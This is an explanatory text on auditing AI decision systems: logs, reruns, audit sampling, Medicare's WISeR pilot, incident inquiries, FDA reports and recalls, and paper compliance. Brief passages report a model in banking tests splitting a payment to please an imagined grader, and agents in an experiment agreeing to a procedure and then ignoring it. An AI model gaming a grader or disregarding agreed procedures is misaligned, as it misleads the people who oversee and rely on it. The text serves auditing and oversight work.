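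Hash chaining can't prove that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. The caretaker in the first section, who signed for alarm tests without pressing a button, could make the same false entries in a hash-chained log. If two supervisors share a login and an entry names the wrong one, the chain will preserve the error. If the logging software stops for an hour while the agent keeps working, the chain will be intact but will contain no record of that hour.

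A second record from an independent system protects better against such errors. If the agent's log records a $40 refund, the payment system should record one too, with the same case number.

### Rerunning the system

An investigator can usually check a credit scorecard's decision by rerunning the same version on the original inputs, which should give the same score. Scores recalculated from newer data are hard to compare with the old ones, as the QRISK2 case showed.

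A generative system may give different answers to identical inputs. A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can change the final decision.

Engineers can make the software always pick the most probable piece of text, but this doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that keeps about seven digits calculates (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) as 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are normally tiny, but they can change which piece the software picks when two are almost equally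 probable.

The system's surroundings change as well. By September, the vendor may have retired the June model, and the customer's balance will be different. Investigators also can't let an agent use its real tools during a rerun, because it might send a real refund. They can instead feed the agent the tool replies stored in the log. This works until the agent makes a request it didn't make in the original run, because the log contains no reply to that request.

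Reruns are therefore better evidence of how a system tends to behave than of what it did on a given day. If the fee agent invents a 12-hour rule in six of 20 reruns, the bank has found a recurring fault. If the rule never appears in the reruns, the agent may still have invented it in June, because a fault that occurs in one run in 20 has about a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 20 reruns.

### Asking the model why

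When an investigator asks the agent why it refused, the agent generates new text based on the conversation and whatever else the software supplies. That text may have little to do with the calculations that led to the refusal. The investigator can test this by editing a copy of the conversation so that the agent appears to have approved the refund, then asking why it approved. If the agent defends that decision just as fluently, its explanation of the refusal is weak evidence of why it refused.

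Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it came before the decision and may have influenced it. In Rupawalla's banking tests, written reasoning showed that a model had split a payment to suit an imagined grader. But written reasoning can omit something that affected the answer or include a reason that made no difference, and some vendors supply only a summary of it. Models may also not do what they say they will. The agents in Shin's experiment often agreed to a procedure and then ignored it.

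A more reliable way to look for a cause is to change one thing and rerun the case many times. If the agent refuses the refund in 16 of 20 reruns with the retrieved passage and in two of 20 without it, the passage probably matters a great deal. If it still refuses 16 times without the passage, the investigator should look elsewhere, perhaps at the customer's account history. The experiment needs the original inputs and the same model version, so it also depends on a good log.

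### Choosing which decisions to check

Most faulty decisions never lead to a complaint, so auditors also check a sample. In a random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, which lets the auditor estimate the fault rate for the whole system. But small samples easily miss rare faults. If 1% of decisions are faulty, the probability that a random sample of 60 contains none is:

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

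The auditor would therefore find nothing wrong about 55% of the time, even though the fee agent, at 20,000 requests a month, would make 2,400 faulty decisions a year. If 5% of decisions were faulty, a sample of 60 would miss every fault only about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault at a rate of 1%, the auditor needs about 300 decisions, which is the rule of three from the previous section in reverse.

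If the auditor recognises only 70% of faulty decisions, the 55% chance of finding nothing rises to about 66%.

In a risk-based sample, the auditor picks the cases most likely to be faulty, such as large refusals, very quick human approvals, or cases with poor scans. Suppose 10,000 decisions include 100 faulty ones, and 60 of those are among 1,000 cases that the auditor considers risky. If the auditor checked a random 60 of the risky cases, the chance of missing every fault would be only about 2%. An auditor who found four faults in that sample could estimate that there were about 67 among the risky cases, but would learn nothing about the other 9,000.

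It therefore makes sense to take both kinds of sample and report them separately. Finding no faults in 60 decisions sampled from the other 9,000 would still be consistent with a fault rate of almost 5% there, or over 400 faulty decisions, so the auditor shouldn't make the random sample too small just because the risk-based one finds more faults.

Faults can also cluster in time. If a bad prompt is live for three days, a random sample of 60 decisions from the whole year has about a 61% chance of including none from those days. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling extra decisions after every change to the model, prompt or policy documents, if the log records when those changes happened.

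An auditor who samples only from the log can't find decisions that the log left out. To check for missing entries, the auditor has to take a sample from another source, such as refunds in the payment system, and look for each one in the agent's log. The auditor also needs to check in the other direction, from the log to the payment system, to find entries for refunds that never happened.

### Privacy and storage

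A complete audit trail for a hospital chatbot contains patients' private questions, so a leak can do a lot of harm. Hospitals can reduce the risk by storing names separately from conversations and recording who opens the log. Firms also need to decide how long to keep their logs. A bank may need its records years later if a customer disputes a refused mortgage, but each extra year adds to the data that someone could steal.

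Deleting personal data from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. A firm can avoid this by storing the personal text separately and putting only its digest in the chain. It can then delete the text without changing any log entry. Someone could still work out a short text, such as a date of birth, by calculating the digest of every possible date. Adding a long random string to the text before calculating its digest prevents this, as long as the firm deletes the string along with the text.

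Text logs are cheap to store. If each of the fee agent's 20,000 monthly requests takes 200 kilobytes, a year's log is about 48 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Images take far more space. A hospital that runs AI on 100 scans a day, at 500 megabytes each, would add about 18 terabytes a year by copying them into the log. It can instead log a digest of each scan and a reference to the copy in its existing archive, if the archive keeps scans for at least as long as the hospital keeps the log.

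Detailed logs also affect the staff whose actions they record. If managers judge supervisors by the time spent on each case, some supervisors will leave cases open while they do something else, and the auditor will lose a useful sign of careless review.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched its WISeR program on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. To be sure that Medicare will pay, doctors in those states now need advance approval for 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections. One private company in each state uses AI to review the requests. CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

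The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked in January for the pilot's records, including any tests for accuracy or bias, and sued for them in March. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) puts the companies' share of the savings from refusals at up to 20%.

CMS released the records in batches. On 27 October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the publication of over 800 new pages. These included demands for information or corrective action that CMS had sent to four of the six vendors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters and the replies:

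| Vendor | CMS's letter | What CMS had found | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three | Took full responsibility; had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February | Online portal, due on 5 January, still not working on the extended date of 5 February | None in the release |
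| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Problems were technical and did not affect clinical review; met deadlines as of 28 February |
| Virtix (Washington) | 17 March | Blank or incomplete decision letters; patterns of refusal that raised questions | None in the release |

CMS also demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. It later required one from Virtix for missing the 72-hour decision deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

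A log that recorded only decisions would have missed several of these faults. Zyter's reviewers could have decided every case on time while doctors and patients heard nothing. Virtix's log might have shown that a letter went out, but only a copy would have shown that it was blank. CMS's letter to Virtix cited complaints from doctors and hospitals, so a vendor's faults may come to light outside its own records.

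Logged approvals can also be misleading. Records that EFF published in September show that Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software would be unfinished and not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did, an approval from that period is not evidence that anyone assessed the request, and an auditor would need a field showing how each approval was made.

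PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that doctors in Arizona with Zyter's approval were refused payment because Medicare required a tracking number that often arrived days later. Without that number, the payment system couldn't match the approval to the claim.

CMS's main answer to critics is that clinicians, not the AI, decide on refusals. It also says that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, and that it audits vendors' decisions, adjusts their pay for quality and takes action when they perform badly. The letters support the claim that CMS acts on bad performance. The pay adjustment looks weaker, since EFF found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Vendors do lose their payment for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, but this deters only the wrongful refusals that patients appeal.

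As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Other evidence suggests that patients waited longer. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. EFF published feedback about Innovaccer in which doctors' offices described patients who were in pain while they waited. Such feedback can't show how common the problem was, because people with bad experiences are more likely to respond.

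#### What the Texas percentages show

The Texas approval rates, 62% at first and 84% after human review, are older than the October records. EFF's complaint cited them in March from Washington Post reporting and attributed them to officials.

Of every 100 requests, 38 failed to win approval at first, and the outcome changed for 22 of them, or 58%. Nonalgorithmic concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved. This may be right, but at least three different processes could produce the same percentages:

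- The AI recommended refusing 38 requests, and clinicians overruled it on 22.
- The AI approved the 62 clear cases and passed the rest to clinicians without a recommendation, so it refused nobody.
- Doctors left documents out of some requests, and clinicians approved them once the documents arrived.

Nonalgorithmic attributes the first figure, 62%, to the AI, while PYMNTS describes it as approval "on the first submission", which fits the third process better. Brian Covino, chief medical officer of Cohere Health, the Texas vendor, expected approvals to rise as doctors learned the documentation requirements, which also suggests that paperwork played a part. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS center in charge of the pilot, said that some difference from other Medicare programs was to be expected at the start.

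On any of these accounts, about one request in five was approved only at a later step. Counting only final decisions would hide those requests and any delay they caused. If clinicians were looking at the same documents as the AI, the figures also show that they didn't simply confirm refusals.

The percentages don't show how many decisions were correct. Some of the 62 early approvals may have broken Medicare's rules, and some of the 16 final refusals may have been wrong, perhaps because the AI's recommendation influenced the clinician. EFF compares the Texas figures with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. But the Medicare Advantage figure includes partial approvals, and CMS chose WISeR's services because it considers them prone to waste or fraud. A lower approval rate in Texas would therefore be unsurprising even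 if every decision were right.

Better records could settle much of this. The complaint quotes CMS's plans to collect data on the number of requests, processing times, decisions, resubmissions and appeals. The resubmission data would show how much of the rise came from missing paperwork. But the quoted examples don't include the AI's recommendation before clinician review, which is needed to calculate how often clinicians overruled the AI. To find out who was right, CMS could have other clinicians review a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing the AI's output.

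Outsiders have had trouble getting even basic figures. When Think Global Health asked the vendors about the data, Cohere and Oklahoma's vendor, Humata Health, referred the questions to CMS. Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS in June to ask for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

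## Post-incident analysis: learning from failures

Post-incident analysis uses the audit trail and other evidence to find out why a system failed, or nearly failed, and what to change. Because it examines what happened in real use, it can reveal faults that reviewers and testers did not think to look for.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way people used it, contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that would have led to harm if someone or something hadn't prevented it. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. If a bank leaves last year's fee schedule where its fee agent can find it, that is a hazard. If the agent quotes the old fee and a supervisor corrects the reply before the customer sees it, that is a near miss. If the customer pays the wrong fee, that is an incident.

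AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) describes a near miss at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A sepsis alert, reportedly from an AI system, set off a protocol that included intravenous fluids for an older patient with a dialysis catheter. A nurse objected that the fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a doctor ordered a different treatment. The next dialysis patient might not have a nurse who objects. An inquiry into a near miss can find the same faults as an inquiry into an injury, so a firm that investigates only injuries misses much of the available evidence.

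### The steps of an inquiry

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, pieced together what had happened from the man's medical records and a statement by an NHS representative. His family doctors' practice used Annie, an Anima Health product that drafts summaries of incoming medical letters for staff to check. Nolan's account covers how the error arose and came to light, so for the later steps this section describes what an investigator would need to do.

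It helps to start an inquiry by recording who noticed the problem and how. In this case, the practice's own checks didn't catch the false diagnosis. The patient happened to have a blood test booked for the day after he opened the letter, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. An older patient with several real illnesses might have gone to the screening without asking why.

The next step is containment, which means preventing further harm before anyone understands the cause. The practice needs to correct the record, cancel the screening, and check whether anyone has prescribed medicine because of the false diagnosis or passed it on to another clinic. It also has to decide whether to stop using Annie or, less drastically, to have a second person compare every summary with its letter until the inquiry ends.

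Containing an incident can destroy evidence, since correcting the record may overwrite the false summary. The investigator should first save the hospital's letter, the summary as Annie produced it, the staff member's corrected draft, and the log entries with the model and prompt versions. The vendor needs to hear about the incident the same day, because its next update could replace the version that failed.

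The investigator then builds a timeline and notes what is still unknown at each point.

| Event | What the investigator still needs to find out |
|---|---|
| The patient goes to hospital with severe tonsillitis | Whether the hospital's letter reached the practice in a form the software could read |
| Annie drafts a summary with chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, from "Health Hospital" in "Health City" | What text the model received |
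| A staff member notices the errors and starts correcting them, gets distracted, and saves the original draft | What the screen showed at the moment of saving |
| The patient receives the screening invitation | How the diagnosis got from the summary to the invitation list |
| The nurse questions the diagnosis | Whether anyone else had acted on the record by then |

The investigator can use the timeline to separate the trigger from the conditions that allowed it to do damage. The trigger was someone saving the wrong draft. The conditions include a model that invented an illness, software that let a draft known to be bad into the record, and probably a screening list that accepted a diagnosis without a supporting test result. The next failure may have a different trigger, such as a new employee or a frozen screen, but the same conditions would allow it to do damage.

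A suspected cause is only a guess until someone reproduces the failure. The summary gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road", which looks like filler text. The scan may have been unreadable and the model made up a letter, a sample document for demonstrations may have got into the live queue, or the model may have received the real letter and not used it. The investigator can run the real letter and a blank page through the same version 50 times each, and search the vendor's sample documents for the address. If blank pages often produce fictional hospitals and the real letter never does, the scanning step is the likely cause. To test for human error, the investigator can ask several colleagues to correct a draft, interrupt them, and see which version they save.

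The same fault may have affected other patients. Searching every record for "Health City" is quick but finds only exact repeats. A better search would look for summaries from hospitals that don't exist, and for patients with a diabetes diagnosis but no supporting blood test or prescription. Anima's other customers would have to search too. Searching other practices matters more for AI faults than for most human mistakes, because a fault in a shared product can be present at every practice that uses it.

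The best corrections make the failure impossible. For example, the software could refuse to summarise a page it can't read, and could delete its own draft as soon as someone starts editing it. A warning message is weaker because people learn to click through warnings, and telling staff to concentrate is weaker still. After the correction, the firm should add the blank page, an unreadable scan, the real letter (without the patient's details) and the interrupted-editing exercise to the tests it reruns after every update.

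A test of the whole process, including the staff, is the check most likely to have caught this failure earlier. Before launch, the practice could have put 50 faulty summaries into a normal day's work in a copy of its record system, then counted how many the staff filed. A documentation review would probably have passed the arrangement, since the NHS representative told Nolan that a human has to review every document. That rule is sound, but nobody can tell from reading it how often an interrupted staff member saves the wrong draft.

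### Causes that a firm can act on

The NHS representative called the episode a "one-off case of human error". That may fairly describe the trigger, but the only thing the practice could change in response is the person. More vigilance would not have helped much, since the staff member had already spotted the mistake.

An error is more likely to recur the more chances staff have to make it. Suppose a practice gets 500 letters a week, one draft in ten needs correcting, and staff save the wrong version once in every 500 corrections. That is an excellent record for a human task, but it still means about five false summaries a year go into patients' files. An NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Improving the drafts or changing how they are saved would each prevent more of these errors than a reprimand would.

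*Incidence and root cause analysis of near‐miss events*, a study of intensive care units, notes that people used to dismiss errors in using medical devices as the user's fault. Researchers now recognise that the workplace, training and safety culture contribute to these errors.

"The model was wrong" is also a poor explanation, because all models are wrong some of the time. In the studies of Epic's sepsis model, most alerts were false even when the software worked as designed. An investigator needs to establish which inputs lead to the error, whether it happens more often than the firm had accepted, and why nobody stopped it before it reached a patient or customer. A useful finding for Annie might be that when a scan is blank, the model invents a letter, and the software files the invented summary unless a reviewer replaces it. This is only a hypothesis, but the vendor or the practice could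 change every step in it. As a rule of thumb, an investigator has found a good enough cause when the firm can write a test that fails before the correction and passes after it.

### What reports to the FDA contain

MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events, is the largest public source of data on failures of medical AI. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths.

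Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues point out that their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that these products are the most dangerous. Some of the glucose reports described users' own mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

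Many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 AI device reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). The missing locations have little to do with AI, since about 90% of all device reports lack them too. The omission is still serious for AI devices because their accuracy can vary so much between sites.

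The categories can also mislead. Both "deaths" involved users of the glucose monitor whose families did not blame the device. Babic and colleagues also object to the label "injury" for a case in which a heart-scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The maker found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Their objection to this label is less convincing, because the product gave the patient a false result either way, and a hospital deciding whether to keep using it would want to know.

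Incident reports often don't show whether AI played any part in a failure. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. In 108 of them (25%), the problem was potentially related to AI, and another 148 (35%) contained too little information to judge. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes similar uncertainty about TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons. Reports to the FDA describe a punctured skull base and two strokes, and both stroke patients allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed. But the FDA doesn't design these reports to establish causes, and Reuters could not verify the allegations.

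*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes a fuller report for AI that would include the software version, the state of the input, the output, what the user did with it, what happened next, the group of patients affected and, where it can be defined, the number of uses. The proposal is reasonable but untested, and a longer form could discourage busy staff from reporting at all. Software could fill in the version, input and output from the log, so the nurse would only have to describe what happened.

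### Recalls

In a recall, the maker removes a product or corrects it, for example with a software update. Recalls vary widely in seriousness. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* lists three classes, the lowest of which is for products unlikely to cause any health problem.

Three teams have used the FDA's public lists to study recalls of AI devices: Lin, Jain and colleagues in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025); Lee, Kramer and colleagues in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025); and Ren, Zheng and colleagues in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

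| Study | AI devices | Devices recalled | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 recalls, of which 75% involved software |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 recalls, of which 43% came within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Half of the recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation |

Lee and colleagues found that the share of recalls that came within the first year was about double that for all devices cleared through the FDA's usual route, which doesn't require new tests on patients. This suggests that early use often reveals faults the clearance process missed. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

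Better testing before launch may reduce recalls, but the evidence is mixed. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Much of that gap disappeared after adjustment for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with the odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it.

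Ren and colleagues found a larger difference between types of device. Makers recalled 12% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2% of those that are software alone. Some recalls of AI devices have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' list includes a probe handle that might crack and a faulty tilting mechanism, along with software that could bring up another patient's scans. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. These companies' products may also have more users, who find more faults.

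Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from any of 18 European countries. The study matched records by maker and device name, so it may have missed some matches. Even so, a hospital that relied on public incident reports would have had little warning of many of these recalls.

All three studies used device lists from 2024 or earlier. The FDA's list has since grown to 1,614 entries, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to monitor generative devices after launch, which is still an open question.

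### Incident databases and the record in finance

Public databases of AI incidents cover more than medical devices but depend heavily on published accounts. The AI Incident Database lists the dialysis near miss in Nevada under 17 February 2026, the day *Scientific American* published the story, although it happened "a few years" earlier. A plot of the database's entries by date would show changes in press coverage, which readers might mistake for changes in safety.

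The databases also define incidents loosely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gives a reason for each classification. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) covers an auditor general's report on software that writes medical notes. The monitor classified the case as an incident, although much of the evidence came from errors during testing, which would count as hazards under the definitions above. Another entry, OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), is about a research study, and its summary is labelled "AI generated". Firms can use these databases to find ideas for test cases, but the entries are poorly suited to estimating failure rates.

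Financial firms keep most of their records of model failures private, so much of the public evidence comes from enforcement cases. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General about the models it used to approve and price loans. One input was the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults at an applicant's college. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the state alleged that this input disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects.

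An investigator could test the suspected cause by scoring the same applications with and without the college's default rate and comparing approval rates between groups. The firm would also need to look for other inputs that stand in for race, such as postcodes. A subgroup comparison before launch might have caught the problem, as might a reviewer who read the list of inputs and asked why other students' defaults should count against a borrower. The settlement required a detailed governance structure, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Such cases can help explain why lenders' models fail, but they are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often it happens.

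### Reports without a count of uses

The number of incident reports means little without the number of times people used the system. Suppose product A has 40 reports from four million uses in hospitals, and product B has 10 reports from 100,000 uses. A has 10 reports per million uses and B has 100, so B has the higher rate even though it has fewer reports.

Under-reporting can reverse the comparison again. People report a fault only if they notice it and then take the trouble to report it:

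reports = uses × fault rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose users of A notice 20% of its faults and report a quarter of those, so 5% of faults lead to a report. A's true fault rate would then be 200 per million uses. If B's users report 80% of all faults, B's true rate would be 125 per million, so B would be safer even though it generates more reports per use. A rise in reports can therefore be a good sign if it means staff have become more willing to report.

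A hospital can estimate how many faults go unreported by checking a random sample of uses. If staff reported 10 faults in 100,000 uses, and a careful check of 1,000 random uses finds five, there were probably around 500 faults in all, of which staff reported about 2%. Because the sample contained only five faults, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 (16 times the number of reports) to 1,170.

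Researchers can calculate incident rates when they can estimate how often a system was used. For surgical robots, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises an analysis of 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons carried out an estimated 1.75 million robotic procedures. From 2007 on, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. Adverse events were roughly twice as common in fields such as heart, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. These rates include only reported events, so the true rates are probably higher.

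Uses of AI software should be easier to count than operations, because the software can log each one. Vendors could publish how often each version is used alongside the number of reports. According to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026), healthcare currently has no central system for tracking incorrect AI outputs or how often they reach patients. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, expanded its reporting network in August 2026 to cover AI errors and near misses.

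### How far to rely on incidents

Incidents are worth learning from mainly because they test the system as people use it. Annie's failure took a bad draft, an interruption and software that kept the wrong version, a combination few testers would have thought of. The vendor also can't select incidents the way it might select test data. An incident is also evidence about the firm's other checks, since all of them missed the fault.

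Evidence from incidents comes too late for the first person harmed. Near misses can provide it earlier, and an inquiry at one hospital can protect patients at hundreds of others that use the same software. But relying on this evidence is acceptable only for faults that are tolerable until someone finds them. It would be reckless, for example, to launch software that sets radiation doses and wait for incidents to show whether it works.

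More fundamentally, some errors never look like incidents. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The model is badly wrong, but no single patient could report a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% risk could still be healthy. Price adds in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that worse performance for some patient groups, or a poor fit with a hospital's routines, falls outside the usual reporting systems.

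Active checks can find many of these errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 clinics in Kenya where clinicians received advice from a language model. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), of which 67 ended up in the final notes. Ordinary incident reporting would probably have caught very few. An error count can also make a system look more dangerous than it is: a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the tool. Incident reports can't replace outcomes analysis or random samples, because a system can have faults even when a firm has received no reports.

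Incident evidence also depends on people being willing to report problems. ECRI named a culture of blame as one of its ten main patient safety concerns for 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026), because staff who don't feel safe reporting problems may leave early warnings unreported. Institutions also have reasons to stay quiet, as a case at Erlanger Baroness Hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, shows.

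The hospital used Sentri7, software from Wolters Kluwer that looks for signs that staff are stealing drugs. In 2025, colleagues noticed that a nurse in the surgery centre was sleepy and slurring his words (Paone, 2026, *AI-powered medication management software used by hospitals often misses drug diversion*). He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him. He had been taking leftover fentanyl for four months. An audit found five occasions when the software should have flagged missing drugs, according to Awesome Capital's *Flaw in AI medication monitoring software comes to light after drug diversion* (2026), which draws on a nursing board order.

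The public still doesn't know why the software failed to flag the stolen drugs. It may not have received the data, or its rules may not have covered drugs left over from surgery. A hospital spokesperson told reporters that the legal team was "debating whether this is something we want to talk about at all", according to CBS News, and the hospital later declined to answer questions. PureSource News notes that hospitals reporting stolen drugs don't have to disclose details about their AI software. Any hospital with similar software can test it by entering a few invented discrepancies into a copy of its drug records and checking whether the software flags them.

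Legal protection can make staff more willing to talk about failures. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, can keep what staff tell it confidential in most circumstances. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation into software that writes up consultations. US law gives similar protection to many reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. But confidentiality can also keep a fault hidden from other hospitals and from the patients it harmed. A sensible compromise is to protect what staff say in interviews but publish the technical cause and the test that reproduces it. In the Erlanger case, other hospitals could then run the five missed events through their own software without learning anything about the nurse.

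## Why a system can pass on paper and fail in use

Erlanger's hospital had software to detect drug theft, so a reviewer checking a list of required controls could have marked that one as present during the four months when a nurse was taking fentanyl. This is paper compliance, which means meeting the written requirements without evidence that the system or its controls work in use. It can happen without dishonesty, because people often conclude more from an honest document than it supports. They can do this in several ways, which need different remedies.

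Some of the best evidence comes from cases involving a military aircraft, a bank's spreadsheets and a city's hiring law, because official investigators later compared the paperwork with what happened.

### A file that covers the design but not the use

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Haddon-Cave, concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe.

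The Nimrod had a safety case, a file meant to identify anything that could destroy the aircraft and to show that the risks were under control. It took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books piece *Normalisation of Deviance*. The defence company BAE Systems did most of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hazard that destroyed XV230 was both. The company didn't disclose how much it had left undone, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team later rated the fatal hazard as tolerable.

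In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that safety cases for old military aircraft described them as designed and ignored wear and maintenance. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod aircraft at their base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and the engineers who dealt with them could have told the people writing the safety case about it.

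The file on an AI model can report better performance than the model achieves in use. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, performed worse on Michigan Medicine's patients than Epic had reported. A reviewer can look for this gap by asking which parts of the file came from people who use the system every day.

### Evidence that is out of date

Many people who worked on the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence, but more than half of it came from before about 1989, when the manufacturer fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, so that part couldn't show whether the new equipment was safe. The air force also started using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

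Evidence about AI can go out of date much faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers of the most advanced models bring out a major release about every 110 days. A firm that audits such a model once a year could be three releases behind by the next audit.

Listing the events that would make each piece of evidence invalid is safer than relying on a scheduled review, because a change may come the day after the review. For a hospital's test of a sepsis model, these events might include a new model version, a new laboratory system, or the opening of a cancer ward.

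### Controls that nobody performs

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives held by its chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The office measured its risk by value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 20. In January, the office was over its value-at-risk limit. At the end of that month, the bank's model reviewers approved a new model, and the office's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses. That put the office within its limit, although it had not reduced its positions.

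The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers had seen that staff ran the new model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets, and had considered this error-prone. The reviewers approved the model with an action plan that required the office to automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether it had, and staff continued to copy and paste.

One of the spreadsheets contained a faulty formula, which lowered the value-at-risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. To calculate how much a rate had changed, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110:

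correct change = (110 − 100) / 105 ≈ 9.5%

spreadsheet's change = (110 − 100) / 210 ≈ 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average made every change come out at half its true size. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility. The error didn't make anyone buy the derivatives, and the bank's report gave it only part of the blame. But a reviewer who had recalculated a single change by hand would have found it.

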